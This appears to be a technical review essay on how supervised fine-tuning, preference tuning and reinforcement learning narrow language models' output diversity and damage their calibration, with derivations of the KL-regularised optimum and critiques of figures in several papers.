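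They then ask what $R$ to expect when developers fit a model to a limited sample. Write $p$ for the target's probabilities for the next token in some context, $q$ for the fitted model's, and $b$ for the average error, $\mathbb{E}[q] - p$, over many independent fits. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\operatorname{Var}(q) + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p\cdot b\Big],$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(q)$ is the sum of the variances of the individual probabilities. The variance and the squared error can't be negative, so they only ever make a model look too narrow. The last term can have either sign. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers that are common in the target, and it can outweigh the other two. A model that has learned its target imperfectly may therefore be too narrow or too varied.

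Skobelev and colleagues found both in practice. They fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on responses to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. Fine-tuning moved these ratios towards 1 from above and below. Skobelev and colleagues call the starting models "base models", but the developers had already instruction-tuned them, so the experiment shows that SFT on human answers can restore variety that an instruction-tuned model lacked.

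They also prove that the gap in collision probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

If the divergence is 0.01 nats, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. This guarantee is useful for survey answers, which are short. It is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1 nat, because no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. For answers of several hundred tokens, an error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to more than 1 nat.

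Together with the Olmo results, this makes the choice of examples a more likely cause of the lost variety than supervised fine-tuning itself. Supervised fine-tuning makes a model about as varied as the sources of its examples, whether those are many people or two other models. Preference tuning is different because its objective can favour a narrow distribution even with unlimited data.

### Reasoning first, and the chat format

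Think models write out their reasoning before answering. To test whether this makes their answers alike, Karouzos and colleagues started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer at once. They report that this recovered no variety in any task, at any stage, and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and is not caused by the format.

The paper's own figures for summaries contradict this. Without reasoning, the finished Think model's embedding distance on Reddit posts rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. On CNN and Daily Mail articles it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, against 0.28 for the base model. But the summaries also got much worse. With reasoning, a language model acting as judge preferred the Think model's news summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time, compared with 50% without it. On Reddit posts the rate fell from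 38% to 12.5%, below the base model's 26%, so a good part of the regained variety may have come from bad summaries.

The claim holds up better on maths, code and questions about contested values, where answers without reasoning were about as uniform as before, or more so, and often less accurate. First-attempt accuracy on HumanEval fell from 88% to 56%. Karouzos and colleagues also acknowledge that the developers had not trained the models to answer without reasoning, and that they measured only the final answers. Two identical answers could come from different chains of reasoning.

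The chat template, the fixed markers that software places around each turn of a conversation, may have its own effect. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (Yun and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that chat templates cause diversity to collapse, but they did not compare answers with and without a template themselves. A small example in the 2022 forum post is consistent with this finding. When janus had text-davinci-002 continue a Python interpreter session that was printing a random number, the model's distribution was fairly flat, even flatter than the base model's. Putting the same code inside a chat worked much less well. At least in this case, the model could still spread probability evenly when given the interpreter prompt, but had learned to be narrow in contexts that look like a conversation with an assistant.

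### Were the missing answers just wrong?

Suppose a base model answers a maths problem 16 times, getting eight right and giving a different wrong answer each of the other eight times. A tuned model that gets all 16 right has much less variety, but it has lost only errors. Karouzos and colleagues associate the view that diversity collapse is mostly quality control with *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025).

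The test used six benchmarks where a program can check the answers. It measured each model's average embedding distance over all 16 answers and again over only the correct ones. If tuning only removes errors, the first figure should fall and the second should stay the same. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the distance over all answers fell by 0.202 between the base model and the finished Think model, from 0.291 to 0.089. The distance over correct answers fell by 0.132, from 0.196 to 0.064, so 65% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted.

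However, the paper's text gives this share as 38% for MBPP. The table below compares the shares in the text with those calculated from the appendix scores for the finished models.

| Benchmark | Loss that remains among correct answers, according to the text | The same, calculated from the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Three maths benchmarks | 57–64% | 60–71% |
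| MBPP (programming) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% | about 10% |

The 38% for MBPP is almost exactly the share that the appendix leaves for errors, so the paper may have swapped the two parts. Either way, the appendix supports the quality-control view less than the text does. On five of the six benchmarks, all except HumanEval, most of the loss is narrowing among correct answers.

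HumanEval is also the least reliable of the six. A model's correct answers can only be compared on problems it solved at least twice, and the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems even once in 16 attempts. Its score therefore comes from at most 23 problems, probably the easiest, where correct programs tend to look alike, while the tuned models' scores come from nearly the whole set. This difference would make the base model's correct answers look less varied than they are and understate how much tuning narrowed them. The appendix also gives the base model's accuracy on HumanEval as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another.

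Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs by measuring the distance between their syntax trees on a scale from 0 to 1. On MBPP, the distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. On HumanEval it barely changed, from 0.59 for the base model to 0.53 for Think and 0.59 for Instruct. The appendix's figures also show that tuning narrowed the correct programs on one benchmark and hardly at all on the other.

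On maths, correct answers lost little variety in absolute terms. The base model's correct answers to a GSM8K problem had a Vendi score of about 1.7 effective answers, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the tuned models. Nearly every model could solve these problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the base model did so for 95% of them. So on GSM8K, tuning mainly made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

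Even so, the loss reduces the accuracy developers gain by sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Much of this difference arises because Think was already at 93%. Two models that both scored about 49% on a set of algebra problems give a fairer comparison. Voting added 7 points for the Think model without its reasoning and 15 for the RL-Zero model trained on maths, whose correct answers were twice as varied.

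Karouzos and colleagues argue that collapse makes things worse when a model's most frequent answer is wrong. Their example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where majority voting lowered Think's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%. But it also lowered the base model's accuracy, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so the drop can't be attributed to tuning.

Some of the largest losses were on tasks with no correct answer to filter by, such as writing a story or giving a view on a contested question. On PRISM, a set of value-laden and controversial prompts, both finished models kept only 22% of the base model's variety. On story prompts, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A language model judged the tuned models' stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time, so many of the lost stories may have been poor. But no human readers took part,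 and the tuned models' stories could be preferred on each prompt even if everybody got roughly the same one.

It is also hard to say which opinions disappeared. On PRISM, the Think model's answers had become similar in embedding distance. But according to a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences, they still contradicted each other on average, about as much as the base model's did. The Instruct model's answers no longer contradicted each other on average. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflected a real range of positions or an inconsistent model.

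## Does tuning make models overconfident?

A tuned model that gives the same answer 16 times out of 16 puts nearly all its probability on that answer. The model is well calibrated if such answers are almost always right, but overconfident if only two in three are, and anyone who relies on an overconfident model's probabilities will trust it too much.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap is 20 points. If it also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, that group has no gap, and the ECE is the average over the two groups, 10 points. In general, researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compute

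$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in bin $m$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence there. Most papers give ECE as a fraction, so 10 points is 0.10.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. A model that gives each of four options 25% and guesses is perfectly calibrated. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a model only to reduce its ECE, and it moved towards this kind of guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is harder to minimise this way. The 100 answers above score 0.25 at 90% confidence and would score 0.21 at 70%, their actual accuracy. A model that could tell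 the 70 right answers from the 30 wrong ones, and set its confidence accordingly, would score lower still.

### Probabilities and stated confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability it gives to the token "B" in a multiple-choice question, or the number it writes when a user asks how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that either can be well calibrated while the other is not. Chat users see only the text, so they depend on the written number.

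The confidence that models state has often been a poor guide to their accuracy. The blog post *are language models good at making predictions* checked forecasts by GPT-4 and found that events it gave a 20% chance happened 35–40% of the time, and those it gave 80% happened 60–75% of the time. Scale AI, a data company, asked several of OpenAI's reasoning models to attach a confidence to each answer on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The model o1 got 8.0% right but stated an average confidence of 93%, and the later o3 got 20.3% right and stated 55%. The exam's makers had kept only questions that leading models failed, which makes overconfidence more likely. Neither test included a base model, so we can't tell from them whether tuning caused the overconfidence.

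Token probabilities allow that comparison, but tuning may change what they mean. A base model's probability of writing "yes" predicts how often "yes" follows in similar text, so it can also serve as an estimate that "yes" is right. Training on reward breaks this link. Suppose "yes" has a 70% chance of being right and each right answer earns one point. A model that always answers "yes" earns 0.7 points on average, while one that answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise earns 0.58. The best policy therefore gives the likelier answer a probability of 100%, even if it is only slightly more likely. The model's token probabilities will then be badly calibrated, even if it still represents the uncertainty internally.

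### GPT-4 and the temperature repair

The best-known early evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Before post-training, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy: answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. After post-training, the two differed substantially. The plots compare only the start and end of post-training, so they don't show which stage caused the change.

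An earlier experiment at Anthropic suggested that the damage might be easy to undo. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) mainly studied untuned models of up to 52 billion parameters. These were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the larger ones more so, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. Without the list, a model would split the probability of a single answer between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing one option with "none of the above" also made calibration much worse, so even untuned models were calibrated only in some formats.

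Kadavath and colleagues then tested models that they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models looked badly miscalibrated, but sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. Suppose that the log-probabilities of two answers differ by 5 nats. The odds are $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, so the favourite has a probability of 99.3%. A temperature of 2.5 divides the gap by 2.5, to 2 nats, which lowers the odds to about 7.4 to 1 and the probability to 88%. If the gap is 1 nat, the favourite's probability falls from 73% to 60%.

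The same temperature corrected the model's confidence on three tests, and across the range of confidence within each. This is stronger evidence than a match between average confidence and average accuracy, which some temperature can nearly always produce. One temperature could only work this widely if a larger gap in log-probability between answers still went with a better chance of being right. RLHF therefore seems to have left the ranking of answers usable and stretched the gaps by a roughly constant factor, as if a calibrated model were sampled at a temperature of 0.4. Anthropic's earlier tests for gender bias are consistent with this, because RLHF models scored much like an untuned model sampled at a lower temperature.

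Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. The experiment also covered only one-token answers. When janus raised the temperature to get more varied full replies from text-davinci-002, the text became incoherent before it became varied.

### Which stage does the harm?

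Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute overconfidence to supervised fine-tuning. They trained LLaMA-7B on equal amounts of data from Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They then measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models.

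Fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and longer training made it worse still. Training on Alpaca did more harm than training on OpenAssistant. After one pass through the data, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the original on MMLU, perhaps because it had learned to follow the question format, but this gain disappeared with further training. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its answers are more alike. In a plot of the answers' embeddings, Alpaca's are bunched together and OpenAssistant's are spread out. Karouzos and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the loss of variety in Olmo 3, but neither group varied the diversity of the data while keeping everything else the same.

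Zhu and colleagues next applied RLHF to the Alpaca model and found no significant further loss of calibration over three passes. But they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. Their own fine-tuning experiments had shown that LoRA greatly limits the damage to calibration, so RLHF may have looked harmless because they used LoRA.

Xiao and colleagues blame preference tuning instead. They tested four open models that had gone through RLHF or DPO and measured ECEs of 14 to 20 points. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a faithful model would give the first answer 70% of the probability that the two share, but preference tuning pushes that share well above 70%. They think this skew carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

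The mechanism is plausible, but they tested a fix for overconfidence, not whether this mechanism causes it. They also chose the four models partly for their poor calibration. They call the problem universal, but they left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, which had decent calibration in their tests. So preference tuning often comes with overconfidence, but some developers seem to avoid or fix it.

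### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

RLVR is another source of overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and rewards each one relative to the group's average. They used no KL penalty, and the model's average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training.

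Accuracy over five maths benchmarks also rose, from 49.0% to 60.4%, so expected calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Ma and colleagues isolate overconfidence with positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Every model that Ma and colleagues tested was already overconfident before RLVR, with an ECE above 0.3 on problems from two years of the American Mathematics Competitions. They call these "base models", but Qwen3-8B had already gone through post-training, so the result can't separate the effect of earlier tuning from that of hard questions. Difficulty clearly matters, since Qwen3-8B's ECE was only 0.075 on MATH-500, where it got 85% right, but 0.486 on the 2025 problems from AIME, a harder competition, where it got 20% right.

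The measurements also have problems. The paper defines positive calibration error as the sum of only some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE. In the results it often is, including the 0.362 against an ECE of 0.248 above, so Ma and colleagues must have calculated it in some other way. The average confidence is also inconsistent with the reported ECE. A model that is 98% confident on average and gets 42.5% of the 2024 AIME problems right must have an ECE of at least 0.55, but the paper reports 0.37. The rise in token-level confidence is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

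Calibration error moved the other way for stated confidence. When Ma and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence after each answer, the positive calibration error fell from 0.426 before RLVR to 0.363 after it, and it fell on all five benchmarks. This is mostly because the model got more answers right. However, its stated confidence became less informative about which answers were right. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, fell from 0.609 to 0.532, where 0.5 is chance.

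Ma and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the reward, which is the same for any correct solution and zero for a wrong one. They claim that the best policy must therefore put all its probability on a single solution, but they prove a weaker result in their appendix, that spreading the probability over several correct solutions earns just as much reward. Collapse is therefore one way to maximise the reward, but not the only one. To maximise it, the model does have to stop giving any probability to wrong answers, and when it can't tell which answers are wrong, it does best by committing to the one it considers most likely to be correct.

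### Scoring that rewards guessing

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, following Kalai and colleagues (2025), point out that most benchmarks also reward guessing, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

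Developers also rarely publish the calibration results that would show this damage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They conclude that calibration will keep getting worse as long as developers optimise for accuracy and don't measure calibration. Their position paper reports no new experiments, and developers may measure calibration internally without publishing the results.

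The scoring argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why the model claims to be sure, since a model could guess and say that it is guessing. Most scoring rules give no credit for honestly stating doubt, however, so they do nothing to keep stated confidence accurate either.

### Restoring calibration, and the cost in accuracy

The easiest fix is to fit a temperature on a small set of questions with known answers. This leaves accuracy unchanged because it can't change which answer ranks first. Xiao and colleagues compared it with two kinds of further training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The first trains the model to produce the correct letter. The second also trains it on the text of the questions and adds a term that pulls its confidence towards its measured accuracy in each confidence bin. The table gives ECE in points, with accuracy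 in brackets, on new questions from the same sources.

| Model | After preference tuning | Temperature | Training on the letter | Training on letter and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5 (62%) | 11.3 | 2.4 (64%) | 9.0 (83%) |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 (43%) | 6.0 | 3.8 (45%) | 4.7 (60%) |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 (62%) | 6.7 | 5.4 (66%) | 9.9 (85%) |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 (63%) | 8.0 | 6.5 (65%) | 9.8 (83%) |

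Adjusting the temperature removed 42% to 60% of the error, which is useful but well short of the near-complete repair in 2022. The adjustment also transferred unevenly to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used for fitting. It reduced Vicuna's error there from 8.5 points to 2.2, but Olmo 2's only from 13.3 to 11.6. Training on the letter reduced Olmo 2's error on the same questions to 2.3. The distortion in these newer models was apparently not a single uniform stretch.

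Training on the letter did not reduce accuracy, and a language model judge rated the repaired models' ordinary replies about as highly as the originals'. The second method raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points but lost part of the calibration. The accuracy gain was mostly limited to the question sources used in training, and was only 2 to 8 points on ARC-Challenge. All of these results concern single-letter answers, so they don't show whether the same training would calibrate a model's longer answers.

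Users can also get better uncertainty estimates without any training. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to six paraphrases of a question instead of six answers to one wording. Disagreement among the answers became a better guide to which ones were wrong, and accuracy didn't fall. The chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to wording than the base version, which was already well calibrated on a single phrasing. Cox and colleagues measured calibration by AUROC, so their results show that the method is better at ranking answers by how likely they are to be right, but not that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

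For RLVR, the obvious approach is to put calibration into the reward. RLCR, a 2025 method, does this by adding a Brier score. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, it reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139 over the five maths benchmarks, while accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.5%. Accuracy fell much more on the 2024 AIME problems, from 40.0% to 32.8%, though that set has only 30 problems. Another 2025 method, CCGSPG, adjusts the reward by token-level confidence. It reduced ECE from 0.248 to 0.230 and accuracy from 60.4% to 57.6%.

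Ma and colleagues argue that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. A model's more confident answers tend to be right more often, so rewarding right answers also raises confidence, when an overconfident model needs to become less confident. However, their derivation treats the accuracy target as fixed, and in practice the gap between confidence and accuracy also narrows when accuracy rises.

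Their own method, DCPO, avoids the conflict by having the model write its solution first and then its confidence, with a separate reward for each. It rewards the solution for being right, and the confidence for being close to a target halfway between the result of this answer and the share of right answers in its group of eight. Each reward affects only its own part of the text. Over the five benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy, about the same as plain GRPO, with an ECE of 0.128. This calibrates only the stated confidence, and the probabilities that govern sampling can stay as sharp as before. Even the stated confidence remained poorly calibrated where the model was weakest. After DCPO, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 5% of the 2024 AIME problems right, with an ECE of 0.367, about half its ECE under GRPO.

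## Why does training on reward narrow the distribution even with a KL penalty?

The KL penalty is meant partly to keep answers varied, but preference-tuned models still tend to give less varied answers than their reference models. Some of this narrowing comes from the objective itself, as you can see by working out which policy would score highest on it.

### The highest-scoring policy

For a single prompt, which the notation can then leave out, the RLHF objective is

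$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. At the maximum, no such trade can raise $J$. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $\pi(y)$ must therefore have the same value $c$ for every answer:

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta = c.$$

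Solving for the log ratio gives $r(y)/\beta$ minus a constant. Exponentiating both sides turns the constant into a factor that rescales the probabilities to sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The factor that multiplies each answer's reference probability therefore grows exponentially with the reward. If rewards are bounded, so is the factor. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that no other policy does as well as $\pi^*$. For any policy, $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so a policy falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. Training on reward with a KL penalty is therefore the same as fitting the policy to $\pi^*$.

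Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference as the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models, and see tuning instead as approximating a target distribution fixed in advance. The penalty strength $\beta$ determines how much the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a weak one amounts to treating the reward as almost certainly true.

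### What happens to a 60/40 preference

Suppose the reference model gives two acceptable answers, A and B, a probability of 50% each, and 60% of raters prefer A. Developers usually fit the reward model so that the share of raters who prefer A equals $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$, and the policy that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model has odds of $e^{0.405/\beta}$ for A over B.

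At $\beta = 1$ the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model answers A 60% of the time, matching the raters, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the model answers A 98.3% of the time and the entropy is 0.12 bits. DPO gives the same result without a reward model, because its loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-likelihood ratios is also 0.405.

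The KL penalty is too small to prevent the narrowing. Always answering A, instead of splitting evenly between the two answers, raises the average reward by 0.203. The KL divergence from an even split is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for always answering A is only 0.069.

Suppose one of the answers is correct and each rater independently picks it 60% of the time. If ten raters all chose A, a Bayesian who started at even odds would also be 98.3% sure of A, since the odds are again $1.5^{10}$. So $\beta = 0.1$ treats the 60/40 preference like ten independent votes for A. This might be reasonable if raters disagree mostly by mistake. But if the choice between A and B is a matter of taste, the 60/40 split is a fact about people that the model should reproduce.

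Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version for two answers. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$, the best policy under RLHF or DPO is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}.$$

Developers reportedly set the KL penalty's weight, $\beta$, typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, then at $\beta = 0.1$ a response preferred by 80% of raters ends up with a probability of 99.9999%. At $\beta = 0.01$, even a response preferred by 51% ends up with 98.2%.

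These are properties of the optimum, and developers often stop training before they reach it. The value of $\beta$ also means little on its own, because only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ enters the formula. If a developer divides the rewards by ten, $\beta = 0.1$ has the same effect as $\beta = 1$ with the original rewards. The amplification is as large as Slocum and colleagues calculate only if the rewards are on the scale of the raters' log-odds.

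If raters like two synonyms equally, the two rewards are equal, and under the formula the tuned model keeps using both words in the same proportion as the reference model did. Slocum and colleagues also expect tuning to remove harmless variety of this kind, but under the formula this happens only if the raters, or an error in the reward model, favour one word even slightly.

### Is the penalty the cause?

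*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty itself, but without the penalty the best policy in the example would answer A every time, so the first explanation seems better.

Slocum and colleagues do identify a real limitation of the penalty, which is that it does two jobs with one setting:

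$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

In the KL penalty, the entropy term $H(\pi)$ rewards variety, and the other term rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. Both terms have weight $\beta$, so raising $\beta$ to get more varied answers also keeps the model closer to the reference.

The KL penalty prevents collapse only in a narrow sense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model could produce. But that probability could be one in a million, and someone who samples the model a few dozen times will almost certainly not see that answer.

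### Answers that earn the same reward

For any two answers, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio is the same as in the reference model for any $\beta$. Suppose a reference model solves a maths problem by a standard method 30% of the time and by an unusual method 2% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy uses the standard method 93.7% of the time and the unusual one 6.2% of the time. At $\beta = 1$ the figures are 52.6% and 3.5%. The standard method is 15 times as common as the unusual one in all three cases.

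GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, 2025, published at ICLR 2026) use this result to help argue that the objective itself lacks a diverse solution. They call a solution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. The best policy in my maths-style example fails this standard because the unusual method remains rare. But the standard is strict, since one in 16 correct answers used the unusual method both before and after training. The objective removed the wrong answers and preserved the existing imbalance among the correct ones, without narrowing their range.

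Their argument is stronger when rewards differ. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, the higher-scoring one becomes $e^{100}$ (about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$) times as likely. A reward model's scores are rarely accurate enough to justify such a large difference.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, $\beta$ determines which one the optimal policy prefers. In one simulation, a common answer had a reward of 0.75, and an answer about 6.7 times less likely under the reference had a reward of 1. The two become equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.132$. Above that value the optimal policy prefers the common answer, and below it the rarer one. Both remain likely within a narrow range of $\beta$, but a developer would have to find that range separately for each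 pair of answers.

### A lopsided reference

The reference can also suppress a minority view when $\beta = 1$, where the raters' preferences are not amplified. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. Suppose that, when a user asks for a drink suggestion, the reference suggests coffee 99% of the time and tea 1%, but 60% of raters prefer tea. The best policy at $\beta = 1$ still suggests coffee 98.5% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would not remove this bias, because it comes from the reference.

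When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that answer length is partly responsible. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer answer is usually far less likely than a shorter one.

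Xiao and colleagues' measurement exaggerates the threat to minority opinions because it compares individual texts, while the coffee example applies when the two answers stand for whole groups of answers. A model can recommend tea in thousands of different wordings, each extremely unlikely, and still recommend tea half the time. Two texts can therefore differ in probability by a factor of a billion without a comparable difference in how often the model expresses each view.

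One proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus, so that the best policy matches the reward model's preferences exactly. But the penalty's reference model had also kept the text readable. OPT-1.3B trained with the bonus produced unnatural text with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) of over 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. A revised version applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model. For Llama-2-7B at $\beta = 1$, this reduced the average divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. But the answers did not become more varied, as their entropy measure fell from 1.05 to 0.79 while their average length grew from 108 tokens to 254.

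### Penalising the divergence in the other direction

The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is the reverse KL. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, has the same direction as the pretraining loss, which pushes a model to cover its whole target distribution. Using the forward KL as the penalty therefore looks like an obvious way to prevent the loss of diversity.

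GX-Chen and colleagues show why it isn't one. The same method as before gives the best policy under a forward penalty:

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. When rewards differ, the higher-scoring answer still takes over as $\beta$ falls, only more slowly. This is how often the best policy gives answer A in the 60/40 example:

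| $\beta$ | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9999% | 98.8% |

The forward penalty leaves the minority view more probability, 1.2% at $\beta = 0.01$, but this is still far below the 40% share of raters who hold that view. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the two penalties are also interchangeable in principle. The best policy under a forward penalty is also the best under a reverse penalty with rewards transformed by a fixed function, which stretches the differences between high rewards.

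According to GX-Chen and colleagues, a flexible model could match a target with two peaks whether it was trained with forward or reverse KL. The usual intuition that minimizing reverse KL fits one peak, while minimizing forward KL spreads over both, comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple for its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. In tuning, the KL penalty also helps define the target, so a fully trained model can be narrow because the target itself is narrow.

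Experimental results are mixed on whether forward or reverse KL works better. Dymetman cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which forward KL and a related divergence improved both the first-attempt accuracy of reasoning models and their chance of solving a problem in several attempts. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths, probably because forward KL kept the entropy higher than was useful. Both results are compatible with the theory of GX-Chen and colleagues, which describes the end point of perfect training. Real models stop short of that point and can't represent every distribution, so the direction of the KL may still matter.

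### Narrowing that comes from imperfect training

With a right-or-wrong reward, the penalised objective should leave the correct answers as varied as in the reference model. Dymetman calls the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero the filtered model. You could sample from it by drawing answers from the reference model and throwing away the wrong ones.

If models trained this way lose variety among their correct answers, something else must be the cause. Dymetman mainly suspects that the model can't represent the filtered model. Learning to repeat one correct answer is easy, because the model only has to make one token very likely at each step. Reproducing the reference's full range of correct answers requires coordinating choices across the entire text. When $\beta$ is small, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety, so training favours the easier solution.

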